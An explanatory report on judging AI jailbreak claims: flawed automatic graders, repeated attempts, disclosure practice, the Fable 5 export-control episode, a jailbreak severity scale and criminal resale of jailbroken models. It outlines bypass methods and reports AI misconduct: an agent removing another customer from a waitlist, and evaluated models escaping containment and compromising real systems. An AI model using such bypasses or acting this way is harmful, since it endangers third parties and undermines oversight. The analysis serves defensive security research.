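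In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said the information was already public. Outsiders could partly check that by searching for the legible text in the screenshots, but finding similar text online doesn't show how much the model helped, because collecting scattered facts and correcting mistakes in them can also be useful to an attacker, though how much that matters is a question of severity.

### When the grader is wrong

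Researchers who collect thousands of outputs can't have an expert read each one, so they usually use software to judge which attempts succeeded. The simplest graders look for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count everything else as a success. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, credits StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, with showing that coarse graders overstate success by counting "empty jailbreaks", answers that neither refuse nor help. StrongREJECT scored how specific and convincing an answer was, as well as whether the model refused. Many researchers now use its criteria, but grading is still a problem.

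Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight kinds of attack on three small downloadable models. One kind had a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, according to a phrase-matching grader, but only 2.7%, the lowest, according to an AI grader using StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 just restated the request, neither refusing nor helping.

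A stricter grader isn't always more accurate. In the same study, a specially trained classifier put the success rate of another kind of attack at 0%, while the AI grader put it at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independently checked labels, so they could show that the graders disagreed but not which one was right.

Bin Safi found AI graders that understate how often a model complies with harmful requests. Eight graders sorted the same 900 answers from one model into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On answers from a second model, one small grader found no compliance at all, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the answers. A grader that called every answer a refusal would have agreed on about 72%, because the reference grader labelled that share as refusals. The small graders mostly mislabelled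 harmful answers as evasive, apparently because they reacted to how an answer was presented instead of what it contained. A company that relied on one of them could report in good faith that a vulnerable model was safe.

Bin Safi's reference grader was itself an AI system, but human volunteers also labelled samples of the answers. They found more compliance than the reference grader did, with rates of 27.1% and 16.5% respectively on the first model's answers. The samples were small, but they suggest that the graders reporting almost no compliance were the ones that were wrong.

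Deliberately wrong answers can also pass as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers in which models responded to a harmful request with something that looked helpful but contained deliberate errors. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and the method based on StrongREJECT did worst. Wu and colleagues' own system still passed 42%, though they did not check each answer separately to confirm that it was wrong.

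In another test, they scrambled ordinary how-to instructions so that some steps came before the steps they depended on. The StrongREJECT method changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the instructions it had originally passed, compared with 61% for their system. Instructions in an impossible order are useless, but a grader that scores how specific and convincing the text is is unlikely to detect the problem.

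Some automatic graders have scored well. *JailMeter* (2026) describes one that extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the harmful question, then decides whether they answer it completely. It agreed with human labels 97.27% of the time, but on a test set built by the same researchers, and high scores on a familiar set have been a poor guide to performance elsewhere. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four established graders with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, they were only slightly better than chance at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. People labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already judged harmful, which left out the easy refusals. That made the test hard but also relevant, because jailbreak claims are about the same kind of answer.

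### The attempts nobody sees

Even a perfectly graded success can mislead if nobody knows how many attempts failed. Take a prompt that succeeds 0.5% of the time. The chance that it fails 400 times in a row is 0.995 multiplied by itself 400 times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^400 ≈ 87%

If a jailbreak prompt works on average twice in 400 tries, a tester patient enough to run it that many times will probably get a screenshot of a success. Someone who sees only the screenshot can't tell this prompt from one that works every time, although the two would be very different for anyone trying to use them.

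The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and the odds stay fixed. Jailbreak hunters usually change the prompt after each failure, so their odds may improve as they go. A claim therefore needs both the total number of attempts, which measures how hard the jailbreak was to find, and the success rate of the finished prompt in fresh attempts, which measures how reliable it is. As an example of total effort, The Decoder reported that participants in the 2025 test of Anthropic's classifiers sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours before anyone passed all eight levels.

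A flaw can be real even if attempts to exploit it rarely succeed. If retries are easy and nobody is watching, an attacker can make 400 of them. Nguyen and colleagues gave one small model the same 50 harmful requests in plain words, without a jailbreak. With one try each, the model complied with none of them. With 100 tries each, the AI grader found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and a rough reading by hand found one for 42%. The phrase-matching grader's figure was 100%, partly because some answers were incoherent. A worthless jailbreak tried 100 times on this model would have looked effective next to a single plain request, so the fair comparison is with 100 plain requests.

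The rules for counting successes can reverse a ranking. In the same study, one attack beat another by 64% to 32% when the first had up to 25 tries per request and the second had one. When the researchers gave both up to five tries, the second attack won by 66% to 16%, although they had also changed how the search worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that judges one treatment by how many patients survive for two years and another by how many survive for three. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two figures measure different things.

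The grader's mistakes also add up over many attempts. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts, 1% of them truly succeed, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly passes 5% of the failures. That would be good performance by the standards of the studies above.

| | Grader reports success | Grader reports failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
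| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 reported successes, or about 15%, are real. The grader mistakes just 5% of failures for successes, but failures are so common that these errors outnumber all the real successes. Its reports would be more reliable if real successes were more common. If 10% of the attempts truly succeeded, about two-thirds of the successes it reported would be real.

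*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request and counts the request as broken if the grader marks any one of them as a success. On one model, this attack would have ranked first among those tested, but it came last after the researchers corrected for the grader's false successes.

Adding more graders helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as the graders in that study did. If a second grader had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the attempts that both passed would be real successes. In the study, however, when all the other graders had misjudged an answer, the remaining one usually misjudged it too, and on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Having a person read the 585 reported successes takes more work, but far less than reading all 10,000 attempts. The researchers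 also recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### What a credible claim should carry

Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures for research papers, including the exact grader, its full instructions, the number of answers it put in each category, and the rates of both harmful compliance and non-refusal. A hobbyist with a single screenshot doesn't need to disclose all of that, but anyone who publicly claims to have jailbroken a named model could reasonably provide the following, most of which reveals nothing about the method.

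| What readers need to know | Publish | Show only to a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model answered | Product, model name, date and time | Complete conversations |
| Whether it works again | Successes out of a stated number of fresh tries | The prompt or method |
| What it got past | Whether a plain request led to a refusal, a block or a switch to another model | The plain request and the response |
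| Whether the answer is good | Who checked it, and whether they checked for compliance or correctness | The answer |
| How much effort it took | All attempts, including those made while developing the method | The record of failures |
| How the tester counted successes | The grader, its instructions and the count in each category | The graded answers |

In SecurityWeek's description, Pliny named the model and the subjects and included some images, which would have left most of the middle column empty. Anthropic's reply would not have been much more complete, since the company gave no counts from its review of usage and did not match its objections to particular screenshots.

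A third party could check a claimed jailbreak without publishing the method. The tester would give the reviewer the method and the complete records in confidence, and publish a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short string of characters computed from them. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the hash, and any change to the files would produce a different one. A matching hash would show that the tester hadn't altered the evidence since publishing it, without revealing what the files contain.

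The reviewer would then set the number of tries and run the method on questions the tester had not seen. They would also ask the same questions in plain words, the same number of times. An expert would grade both sets of answers without knowing which were which. To learn which model had answered and whether a classifier had intervened, the reviewer would need the company to look up the conversations in its logs. This would not disclose the prompts to the company, which already has them because the tester typed them into its product.

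Most of the questions could be harmless. Nikolić and colleagues' arithmetic problems about bombs test whether a jailbreak gets past trained refusals and whether the model can still reason correctly afterwards. For classifiers, the reviewer could use harmless requests from Anthropic's safety margin. Success would show that the method can get past the classifier on borderline requests, but not that it works on clearly dangerous ones, which the classifier is probably better at blocking. To test that, someone with the right expertise and the company's permission would have to try a few dangerous requests and store the answers securely.

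The reviewer could publish a result as short as "The named model answered 14 of 20 blocked requests with the jailbreak and 0 of 20 when asked plainly". Bin Safi has already released jailbreak research in a similar form. The public archive contains the labels, the graders' votes and the grading instructions, while access to the models' answers is restricted. Other people can recompute every percentage without reading any harmful answers, but they have to trust whoever labelled the answers or get permission to read them.

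## Judging how serious a finding is

A confirmed jailbreak means a safeguard failed, but what it exposed could be anything from a rude song to a working cyberattack. Someone still has to decide whether to ignore the finding, fix the safeguard next month or take the product offline immediately. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had about a day to make that decision about Fable 5, with no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Users lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

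Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for everyone else, with safeguards meant to block only the dangerous hacking abilities.

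### From a test to a shutdown

By June 11, researchers at Amazon had found a way past those safeguards, and Amazon had told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that was supposed to be about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

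Accounts of June 12 differ. An official said the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which users that covered, so it had shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

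The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security problems, work on standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

### Whose reports governments act on

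Amazon is a very different kind of tester from Pliny. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first 12 Glasswing partners. It's unclear whether anyone asked Amazon to run this test. Nolan notes that a source told Politico the government wanted Amazon's feedback on the new model, but according to other accounts, Jassy raised the matter himself.

A reporter's credibility is evidence that a finding is true, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous it is. David Sacks, a White House adviser who defended the order, stressed that the warning came from a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government. That was a sensible reason to take it seriously. Amazon also stood to lose money if Anthropic lost a product, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

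Less well-connected testers were also finding jailbreaks. 0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI models, wrote in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that 11 of its catalogued jailbreaks had worked on Fable 5 before the shutdown, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Pliny announced a jailbreak the same week, which Anthropic denied. Officials may have paid some attention to such claims, since CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher whose findings reportedly alarmed them. But according to Axios, calls from Amazon and at least five other companies led to the shutdown.

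An independent tester with a much more alarming finding got much less attention than Jassy, who could call the Treasury secretary. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak of its model, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), which he wrote with Adam Gleave.

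Even a trusted reporter's finding doesn't always lead to government action. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. No export controls followed. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't exceed Mythos's level of capability.

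The government was also already worried about Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organization it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic's side said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. Amazon's report therefore reached officials who already had export controls in mind, and nobody can tell from one case how much it mattered that the report came from Amazon, compared with the model itself or the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

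Officials seem to have judged the rebuttal by who made it, too. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She thought it showed nothing alarming. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her may have made things worse.

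### How serious was the bypass?

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that only the guardrails separated a consumer product from the cyber capabilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had lobbied to have regulated as a cyberweapon. He found it hard to see how bypassing them could not be serious. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused.

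This argument is stronger than Anthropic's supporters usually admitted. If outsiders got through in two days, an official couldn't know what a hostile government would manage in two months. A short pause would have cost Anthropic some revenue, but a stolen hacking capability can't be taken back.

Anthropic based its argument on what the bypass had produced. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that when it gave the same problems to weaker models, many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic also warned that a general rule of recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing new models, because all models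 have such weaknesses.

Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read the unpublished report, gave the most detailed account of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but would repair it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this everyday defensive work that nobody could block without making the model worse at defense.

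Kahn pointed out that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets. A script that tests a repair may also have to attack the flaw to see whether the repair holds. That could be why Moussouris described tests and Anthropic described an exploit.

Moussouris was only partly right that the behavior couldn't be fixed. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Sacks can fairly say that a fix was possible, but it took over two weeks, and the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down.

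Amazon's test, as Moussouris described it, couldn't show which side was right about the danger. Researchers can use known and planted flaws to check whether a safeguard lets a request through, because they already have the answers. But these flaws are a poor measure of how dangerous the result is, because weaker models may find them too. Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique could have gotten something new out of Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it described no test on flaws that only Mythos can find.

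Suppose evaluators run such a test on 50 difficult flaws, of which the best freely available model finds 5 and Mythos 5 finds 30. If a jailbroken Fable 5 finds 6, the bypass is a minor problem. If it finds 28, the bypass exposes nearly all of the capability the safeguards were meant to protect, and Sacks was right to be alarmed. The flaws would need to be secret, so that they couldn't have appeared in any model's training data, and the evaluators would have to keep the results secure.

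About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, arguing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the report, and Anthropic has written that Mythos 5 does both more effectively than any other model. The signers' experience is good evidence that other models can do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's test, but weaker evidence about what a complete bypass would make possible.

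The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined both the original safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its favorable verdict carries some weight. But the verdict is known from Anthropic's own post, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong and still have one serious gap. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reported that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic had not claimed that CAISI did so.

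### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the episode that companies and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version soon after Fable 5 returned. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only cybersecurity and has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

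The level depends on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
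| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain, also called uplift, is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with AI models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak might need a very patient prompter and still produce work that impresses a professional hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker may still need an expert to pick out the good answers.

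The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. One exception is that if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Without this rule, a well-known technique that yields only useless information could still get a high total from the other three axes.

Raters can also raise the computed level if they think the arithmetic understates the risk, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, can be combined with other known jailbreaks, or produced one especially dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

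A drawback of adding the scores is that a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for being dangerous. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A well-known trick that helps attackers only slightly could score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, for a total of 13. A secret technique that produces expert-level attacks of several kinds, but takes skill to use, might score 4, 3, 1 and 0, for a total of 8. Most people would consider a leak of the second one worse. A rater could raise the second one's level by hand, but nobody could lower the first one's.

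Applying the scale to Amazon's report would have narrowed the argument considerably. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models establishes that the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of any other factor. Moussouris's view that the behavior couldn't be fixed, normally a reason to raise the level, wouldn't change that. If Sacks was right that the bypass opened up the capabilities of Mythos, the capability gain would be near the top, and the technique would also score high for ease because it was simple. The two sides could then have spent the weekend testing Fable 5 on harder code.

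### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. It is a weakness in Log4j, a free component of many Java programs, and it lets attackers run almost any code on an affected system. An estimated tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable to it, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021, and the model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could. The attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems whose owners didn't know they needed protecting, so the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same code, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model's answer could be identical in both cases,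 but the rating is lower today because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

This is a reasonable way to rate a jailbreak, as long as nobody mistakes it for a rating of the flaw. Log4Shell scores 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. Attackers were still trying to exploit it in 2025, and a company that never updated its software is still vulnerable.

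### What CVSS got wrong

CVSS rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, and security teams have used it as a common standard for nearly two decades. The newsletter Resilient Cyber notes that the score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Many organizations nevertheless used it to decide what to fix first, and the newsletter cites research that found this no better than picking flaws at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that considers such circumstances.

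The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because it accounts for what attackers can already do and how easily they can get the technique, but it leaves out where the model is running. A jailbreak that is embarrassing in a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic can't know everywhere customers have installed its models, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most didn't adjust their CVSS scores.

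### When the baseline moves

A jailbreak's rating can quickly go out of date if it depends on a comparison with other tools. Moussouris expected many foreign and downloadable models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. If they did, a jailbreak rated critical in June could be rated informational by December. A rating should therefore include its date and the tools used for comparison.

A less obvious problem arises when several companies use the same argument. Suppose three companies release equally capable hacking models with weak safeguards. Each can truthfully report that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the other two provide. All three jailbreaks get CJS-0, even though the public is in more danger than before any of the models came out. Jassy seems to have had something like this in mind, since Herrera and Nolan report that he told Bessent he was worried about the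 cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

It helps to separate what other models do freely from what they do only when jailbroken. Anthropic said in June that public models found the flaws in Amazon's report without any bypass, which makes the comparison fair. If those models had also needed a jailbreak, counting them in the baseline would have made one company's broken safeguard seem less serious because another's was broken too. An earlier scoring system, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, instead gives a technique a higher score the more models and vendors it works against.

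A rating can also become too low. A technique that gets only harmless help from today's model might still work on a more capable successor, and the capability gain would then jump without anyone discovering anything new. Developers should rerun old CJS-0 jailbreaks on every new model, which would take little work because they already have the prompts.

### Secret and public jailbreaks

The discoverability axis makes a rating depend partly on how the tester behaves. A technique scores 0 on that axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the highest score if the tester posts it online. This accurately reflects the immediate danger, because an attacker can't use a technique that only one careful researcher knows.

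Scoring a technique as more severe once it is public creates an awkward incentive, because a tester who reports privately gets a lower score than one who posts the same technique on X. This puts the careful tester at a disadvantage if the company uses the score to decide which reports to fix first, or if testers see it as a measure of their skill. A tester who is tired of waiting for a fix could also raise the score by publishing.

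Secrecy is also hard to verify, because someone else may have found the technique even if the tester has told nobody. Nolan describes a Semafor report that US officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. If the suspicion was right, a score of 0 for confidentiality would have been badly wrong. The draft partly addresses this by giving full marks to techniques that are easy to find, even before publication, and Amazon's was simple. But people who already know a technique are not well placed to judge how easy it is to find.

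One solution would be to publish two severity levels for each finding, one for the present and one that assumes the technique becomes public. The first would help a company or government decide whether to take drastic measures before the weakness is fixed. The second would determine how urgently to fix it, and would be the same whether the finding was reported privately or publicly.

### Who should do the rating

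The developer currently makes most of these judgments. The most important is capability gain, because a finding must be rated at least 1 on that axis to be scored at all. The floor prevents the developer from lowering a finding's score later, but not from giving it a low score at the start.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to give findings low severity scores, because they like to boast that their models survive outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, and reports that even with those connections, companies dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them. Both writers find jailbreaks themselves, which may incline them to think jailbreaks are important. They support the CJS scale but want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply.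 A tester who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber makes a similar complaint, comparing the arrangement to software vendors running their own vulnerability scores. It favors merging the work with that of a neutral body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of security risks. OWASP is developing a score for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so it would not be entirely independent of the developers either.

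CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, run it against models from across the industry, and then rate it. They would rate it on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the technique). Only depth has no close counterpart on Anthropic's scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This matters a great deal for hacking, because an attack usually takes many steps.

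A government isn't neutral by default, even though it can test rival companies' models and has no product to protect. In June, the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon contract. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports restricting some AI exports, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility toward the company raised questions about whether objective security concerns were behind the order. Sacks denied any connection. A published scale would at least have required the officials to state the jailbreak's score and explain it.

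The tester and the developer could each score a finding before seeing the other's scores, and an outside expert could then examine only the axes on which they disagree. For Amazon's report, they would probably have disagreed on capability gain. The expert would have needed Amazon's method, access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a set of flaws that weaker models can't find.

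## Harm done by testing and by publishing the results

Independent testing can expose someone's data or damage a system, even if the tester never tells anyone about it. Reporting or publishing the results can also help criminals, lead a company to block honest users, or overwhelm its staff with weak reports. There is much better evidence that fixes block honest users than that criminals copy published jailbreaks, although copying is the most obvious worry.

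### Harm from the test itself

Most chatbot jailbreaks affect only the tester, because testers type into their own accounts and nobody else sees the answer. The risk rises when a test involves other people's data or a system that other people use.

In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data, including strangers' contact details. Their test directly caused that exposure, which they could hardly have avoided because they were testing whether the model would reveal such things. Further harm would depend on who else saw the details.

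AI agents make accidents more likely because they take actions as well as answer questions. The security writer Schneier (2026) retells how Andrew, an Australian, had an agent book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book weeks further ahead than the gym meant to allow. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, and it reported that it had removed another customer from the list. The harm was small and its cause was clear. Andrew wasn't testing anything, but a tester who asks an agent what is possible could also find that it has gone ahead and done it.

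A far more serious accident happened in a test that had permission. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and the models escaped their closed test environment, found and combined real vulnerabilities, and compromised systems in everyday use. Authorization covers the developer's own product, so it didn't protect anyone else who depended on those systems. A hobbyist running a capable agent at home would probably have weaker containment than a large company. The incident shows that such a breach is possible, but not that independent testers have caused one.

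Dangerous output such as weapons instructions is a risk mainly if it reaches other people. It could leak from the tester's chat history or from any computer where the tester saved it. But creating an illegal image can be harmful even if nobody else sees it. The groups that investigated Grok avoided that problem by counting images that users had already posted.

Testers can also suffer from what they read. The jailbreaker Tagliabue told the Guardian, "I've seen other jailbreakers go beyond their limits and have breakdowns." This is one person's account of other people, so it can't show how common breakdowns are or whether the testing caused them. Hobbyists are probably the least protected, since they have no employer to limit their hours or pay for counselling.

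### What criminals are selling

By 2024, criminals could buy anonymous access to a jailbroken chatbot. The security company TrendAI found sellers who guaranteed that their jailbreak prompts would work and updated them as developers blocked the old ones.

More recent sellers offer complete products. Maor (2026), in *Cato CTRL Insights*, follows a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim, who joined a cybercrime forum in March 2026 and posted a guide to bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards. Another forum user confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked. On June 21, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and runs partly on Claude Opus 4.8. He had bought access to Claude from an unofficial reseller for $4.

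Trim was offering the first 50 users free access to the tool and still looking for partners to help make money from it, although *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Trim as selling a commercial product. Neither Maor nor Mascellino identifies a paying customer or a victim, so there is evidence that Trim built and advertised the tool, but not that it has hurt anyone.

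Kriminal.ai is more clearly a business. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, it sells subscriptions to an AI with "no guardrails", starting at $12.99 a month. The website's code lists xAI's Grok as the main model for all chats, although Kriminal says its service is not a jailbreak of someone else's model. When the researchers asked the service for its instructions, it returned a block of text meant to switch off the underlying model's restrictions. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how it gets access. It claims more than 2,300 active users, which outsiders can't verify.

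ThreatDown found similar arrangements behind other criminal AI services, including WormGPT and Xanthorox. SiliconANGLE reported that Grok's usage policy bans both jailbreaking Grok and reselling its output. Kriminal does both, but an independent tester who jailbreaks Grok also violates the policy, even without reselling anything.

### Whether the methods came from independent testers

Nobody has traced either product's jailbreak to an independent tester. Maor presents the March methods as Trim's own, and ThreatDown doesn't say who wrote Kriminal's block of text.

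The closest thing to a link is Trim's statement that his June tool used instructions derived from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Earlier that month, Pliny had published a file, 120,000 characters long according to HEAL Security, that they said was that prompt. The timing fits, but Trim could have gotten the prompt from someone else or extracted it himself. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that on June 10, the day after Fable 5's release, a Russian-speaking forum user called d4rm3an also claimed to have extracted the prompt, and shared a jailbreak file with other forum members.

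Comparing the texts might not show whether Trim copied from Pliny. If Pliny and d4rm3an both extracted the real prompt, their versions would be nearly identical, and Trim's would match both. Investigators would need to find a mistake or omission that appears only in Pliny's file and Trim's.

Even then, the leak may not have mattered much. Maor argues that attackers who know a model's exact rules can write requests that avoid them. But Trim's tool ran on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5's defenses as trained refusals, classifiers and a search for patterns of misuse, and a system prompt wouldn't show an attacker which requests a classifier would block.

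Criminals may not need published jailbreaks. Talos examined logs that attackers' AI tools left on computers and found no sophisticated bypasses. Most of the attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When one attacker's model refused, he switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Such models are easy to get. SiliconANGLE reported that ThreatDown counted 6,644 on Hugging Face under labels such as "uncensored", with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Most of those downloads may be harmless, but criminals can use these models instead of the jailbreaks Pliny publishes.

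Published jailbreaks are probably more useful to criminals when a model is both unusually capable and well protected. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, which varied more than a hundredfold. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Anyone who published one would spare criminals a large expense, and an uncensored model without the same abilities would not fully replace the jailbroken one. Talos's logs are weak evidence about this case because they come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and more careful attackers may use better methods.

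ZeroFox found no Fable 5 jailbreaks for sale on Telegram by June 16, although an account there had offered jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and other models. Criminals share and sell jailbreaks, and they could easily copy them from independent testers, who post in public, but evidence that they have done so is still missing.

### Honest users pay for the fix

Over-blocking has a much clearer cause. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it trained to stop Amazon's technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Companies have an incentive to play down such side effects, so the admission is good evidence.

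Anthropic didn't say how many more requests the classifier flags, but even a small increase could affect many people. If the share of harmless coding requests it flags rose from 0.5% to 1%, for example, 5,000 more out of every million would go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users would still get answers, but some answers would be worse.

Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who had read Amazon's report, had warned that a fix would slow down defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that it had, because defenders do routine coding and debugging every day. She added that most of the organizations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign or downloadable models. She compared the situation to the 1990s, when US export controls on strong encryption led web services to use weak encryption that attackers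 could break.

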